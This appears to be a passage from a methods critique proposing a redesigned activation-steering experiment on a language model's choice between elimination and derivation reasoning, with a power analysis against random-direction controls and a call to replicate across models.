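Sahoo and colleagues started with at most 30 wrong answers, kept those that seemed to use the type of reasoning they wanted to steer away from, and tested up to 15 of them. The redesigned study would test for a change in strategy, whether or not steering corrects the answer, so it could use every open prompt.

The team could use half of the 600 open prompts to find a direction by subtracting the average state before derivation from the average state before elimination. Because all these prompts are open, the presence of options can't contribute to the direction. To keep reasoning type from contributing too, the team should calculate the difference within each type and then average the three differences. It would then steer the model on the other 300 prompts, using this direction and 99 random ones of the same size.

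In the last column of the table, the model uses elimination on 30% of open prompts. Suppose random directions leave this average unchanged but differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Sampling only 300 prompts adds more variation, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of about

√(3² + 30 × 70 / 300) = 4 points

If only three random directions do at least as well as the targeted one, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. To get a p-value that low, the targeted direction has to reach about 37%. If its true rate is 40%, it has about an 86% chance of reaching 37% on 300 prompts. With 15 prompts, the chance of a significant result would be about 20%. The larger experiment needs 30,000 responses, compared with 315 in the original.

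Even this experiment would usually miss an increase of 5 points, and adding prompts wouldn't help, because some random directions would have effects almost as large. The team should therefore run a pilot study to measure how much the effects of random directions vary before choosing a sample size. The variation can be much larger than 3 points. When Xu removed random sets of attention heads as a control, the effect on accuracy sometimes had a standard deviation of about 30 points.

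The team should also repeat the experiment in other models. On the task with names, Xu found that removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 in OLMo 1B and 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Models of similar size can evidently solve the same task in different ways, so format could be a confound in one model but part of how another solves the task.
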